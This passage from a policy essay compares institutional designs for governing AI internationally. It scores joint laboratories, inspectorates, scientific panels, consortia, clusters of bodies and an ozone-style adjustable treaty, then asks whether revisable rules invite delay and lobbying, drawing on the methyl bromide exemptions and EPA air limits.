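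The current system is roughly a cluster of overlapping bodies. In 2023, the G7 group of rich democracies agreed on a voluntary code for AI developers within about five months of starting work on it. Government AI safety institutes compare their tests, the Council of Europe has a treaty on AI and human rights, and the UN has a scientific panel. These bodies can try several approaches at once, but none of them can impose a worldwide limit on the leading companies.

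### Scoring the designs

The scores below run from 1 (weak) to 5 (strong). They are rough judgements based on the record of the nearest existing institution, so they are a better guide to how such bodies behave than to how well they would handle AI. The last row adds a treaty with adjustable limits, like the one on ozone.

| Design | Speed | Enforcement | Breadth of membership | Resistance to capture | Ease of revision |
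|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint laboratory | 2: CERN was quick, but ITER is 18 years late | 2: It controls its own work, and outsiders need a separate ban | 2: CERN began with 12 countries, and ITER has seven members | 2: A few leaders shut critics out of the Human Brain Project | 2: ITER took eight years to replace an unrealistic schedule |
| Inspectorate | 2: Wider nuclear powers took six years after Iraq | 3: Inspectors report violations, but vetoes can block punishment | 4: Nearly every country accepts some nuclear inspection, but the main powers accept little | 4: Inspectors reported that Iran was complying even after Washington left the deal | 2: Each country chose whether to accept wider powers |
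| Scientific panel | 3: AI reports come yearly, climate assessments every six or seven years | 1: It can only advise | 5: The climate panel has 195 member governments | 3: Governments approve climate summaries line by line | 5: Each report replaces the last |
| Intelsat-style consortium | 4: First satellite within eight months | 2: Members had to consult before launching rival systems, but could still do so | 3: 11 countries at first, more than 100 later | 2: The American member began with about 61 percent of the shares | 4: Members renegotiated the terms within nine years |
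| Cluster of bodies | 4: The G7 wrote its AI code in about five months | 1: The code is voluntary | 3: Poorer countries can't attend every forum | 3: There is no single target, but powerful countries can attend them all | 3: Each body can change alone, but joint change took decades in trade |
| Adjustable treaty | 4: Members went from halving CFCs to a 1996 ban in five years | 4: Members restrict trade with outsiders and suspended North Korea's trade in one group of chemicals in 2025 | 5: 198 members | 3: American farmers kept exemptions for a pesticide until 2016 | 4: Listed chemicals are easy to adjust, but new ones need ratification |

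Adding up the scores in each row would be misleading because the qualities depend on one another. A scientific panel is broad and easy to revise largely because it has no power to compel anyone. The adjustable treaty scores best overall, but it governs products that companies could replace. An AI treaty with the same wording might well score lower on breadth and enforcement.

Governments can also combine these designs. The ozone treaty combines expert panels, reporting and adjustable limits, and it could have included tougher inspections. An AI agreement could start with a panel and a few common tests, then add inspectors and binding limits once governments agreed on what to measure. Starting with a laboratory or consortium would be harder to undo, because members would have money, staff and perhaps a dangerous system in one place.

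### Whether revisable rules invite delay and lobbying

If officials can revise a rule, companies have a reason to wait, and lobbyists get another chance to influence it at every review. Suppose a company can install safety equipment for $10 million now or for $14 million in a rush just before the deadline. If it waits, it pays the $14 million only if officials keep the rule, so waiting is cheaper on average when the chance that they will drop it is above about 29 percent. If many companies wait, they can tell officials that the industry isn't ready, which makes officials more likely to drop the rule.

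The ozone treaty required rich countries to stop using methyl bromide, a pesticide, by 2005, except for shipping and quarantine. For that year, American strawberry growers and other farmers won exemptions equal to more than a third of the country's 1991 use. But they had to reapply each year and show experts that they had no workable alternative. The exemptions shrank and ended after 2016. Lobbying delayed the end of these uses by about eleven years, whereas a permanent exemption would have let them continue.

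Designers can reduce the incentive to wait by making a rule harder to loosen than to tighten. The ozone treaty works partly this way, since members may always adopt stricter rules at home and have mostly moved its phase-out dates earlier. But strict rules can be mistaken too. The EPA has relaxed some air limits after reviewing the science, which a one-way rule would have prevented. For AI, a one-way rule makes more sense for limits on the most dangerous training than for rules on ordinary products.

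Keeping the old rule in force until a new one replaces it also removes the incentive to drag out the talks. The EPA's air limits work this way, and the lawsuits over missed reviews came from people who wanted the agency to act.

Separating the review of evidence from the policy decision makes lobbying easier to see, but it can't stop a government from changing its position. The EPA tightened its yearly limit on fine particles from 12 to 9 micrograms per cubic metre in 2024, after its outside scientists had reviewed the evidence. In November 2025, under a new president, it asked a court to strike down the tighter limit.

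Defenders of revisable rules can fairly reply that permanent rules attract lobbying too. Companies fight hardest over rules they expect to be permanent, and afterwards they seek exemptions or sue. McCray and colleagues add that nobody pays for research on a question officials have declared closed. A scheduled review gives scientists a deadline for producing results that can inform the revised rule.

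Most of the people who best understand AI systems work for the companies that build them. A review panel would need their knowledge to avoid missing important facts, but if it depended on them, the companies could easily capture it. The ozone panels accept industry experts and make them declare their interests. They also benefit from rivalry, because companies selling substitutes can contradict companies defending the old chemicals. An AI panel would need a similar mix of rivals, along with government testers who can examine the models for themselves.
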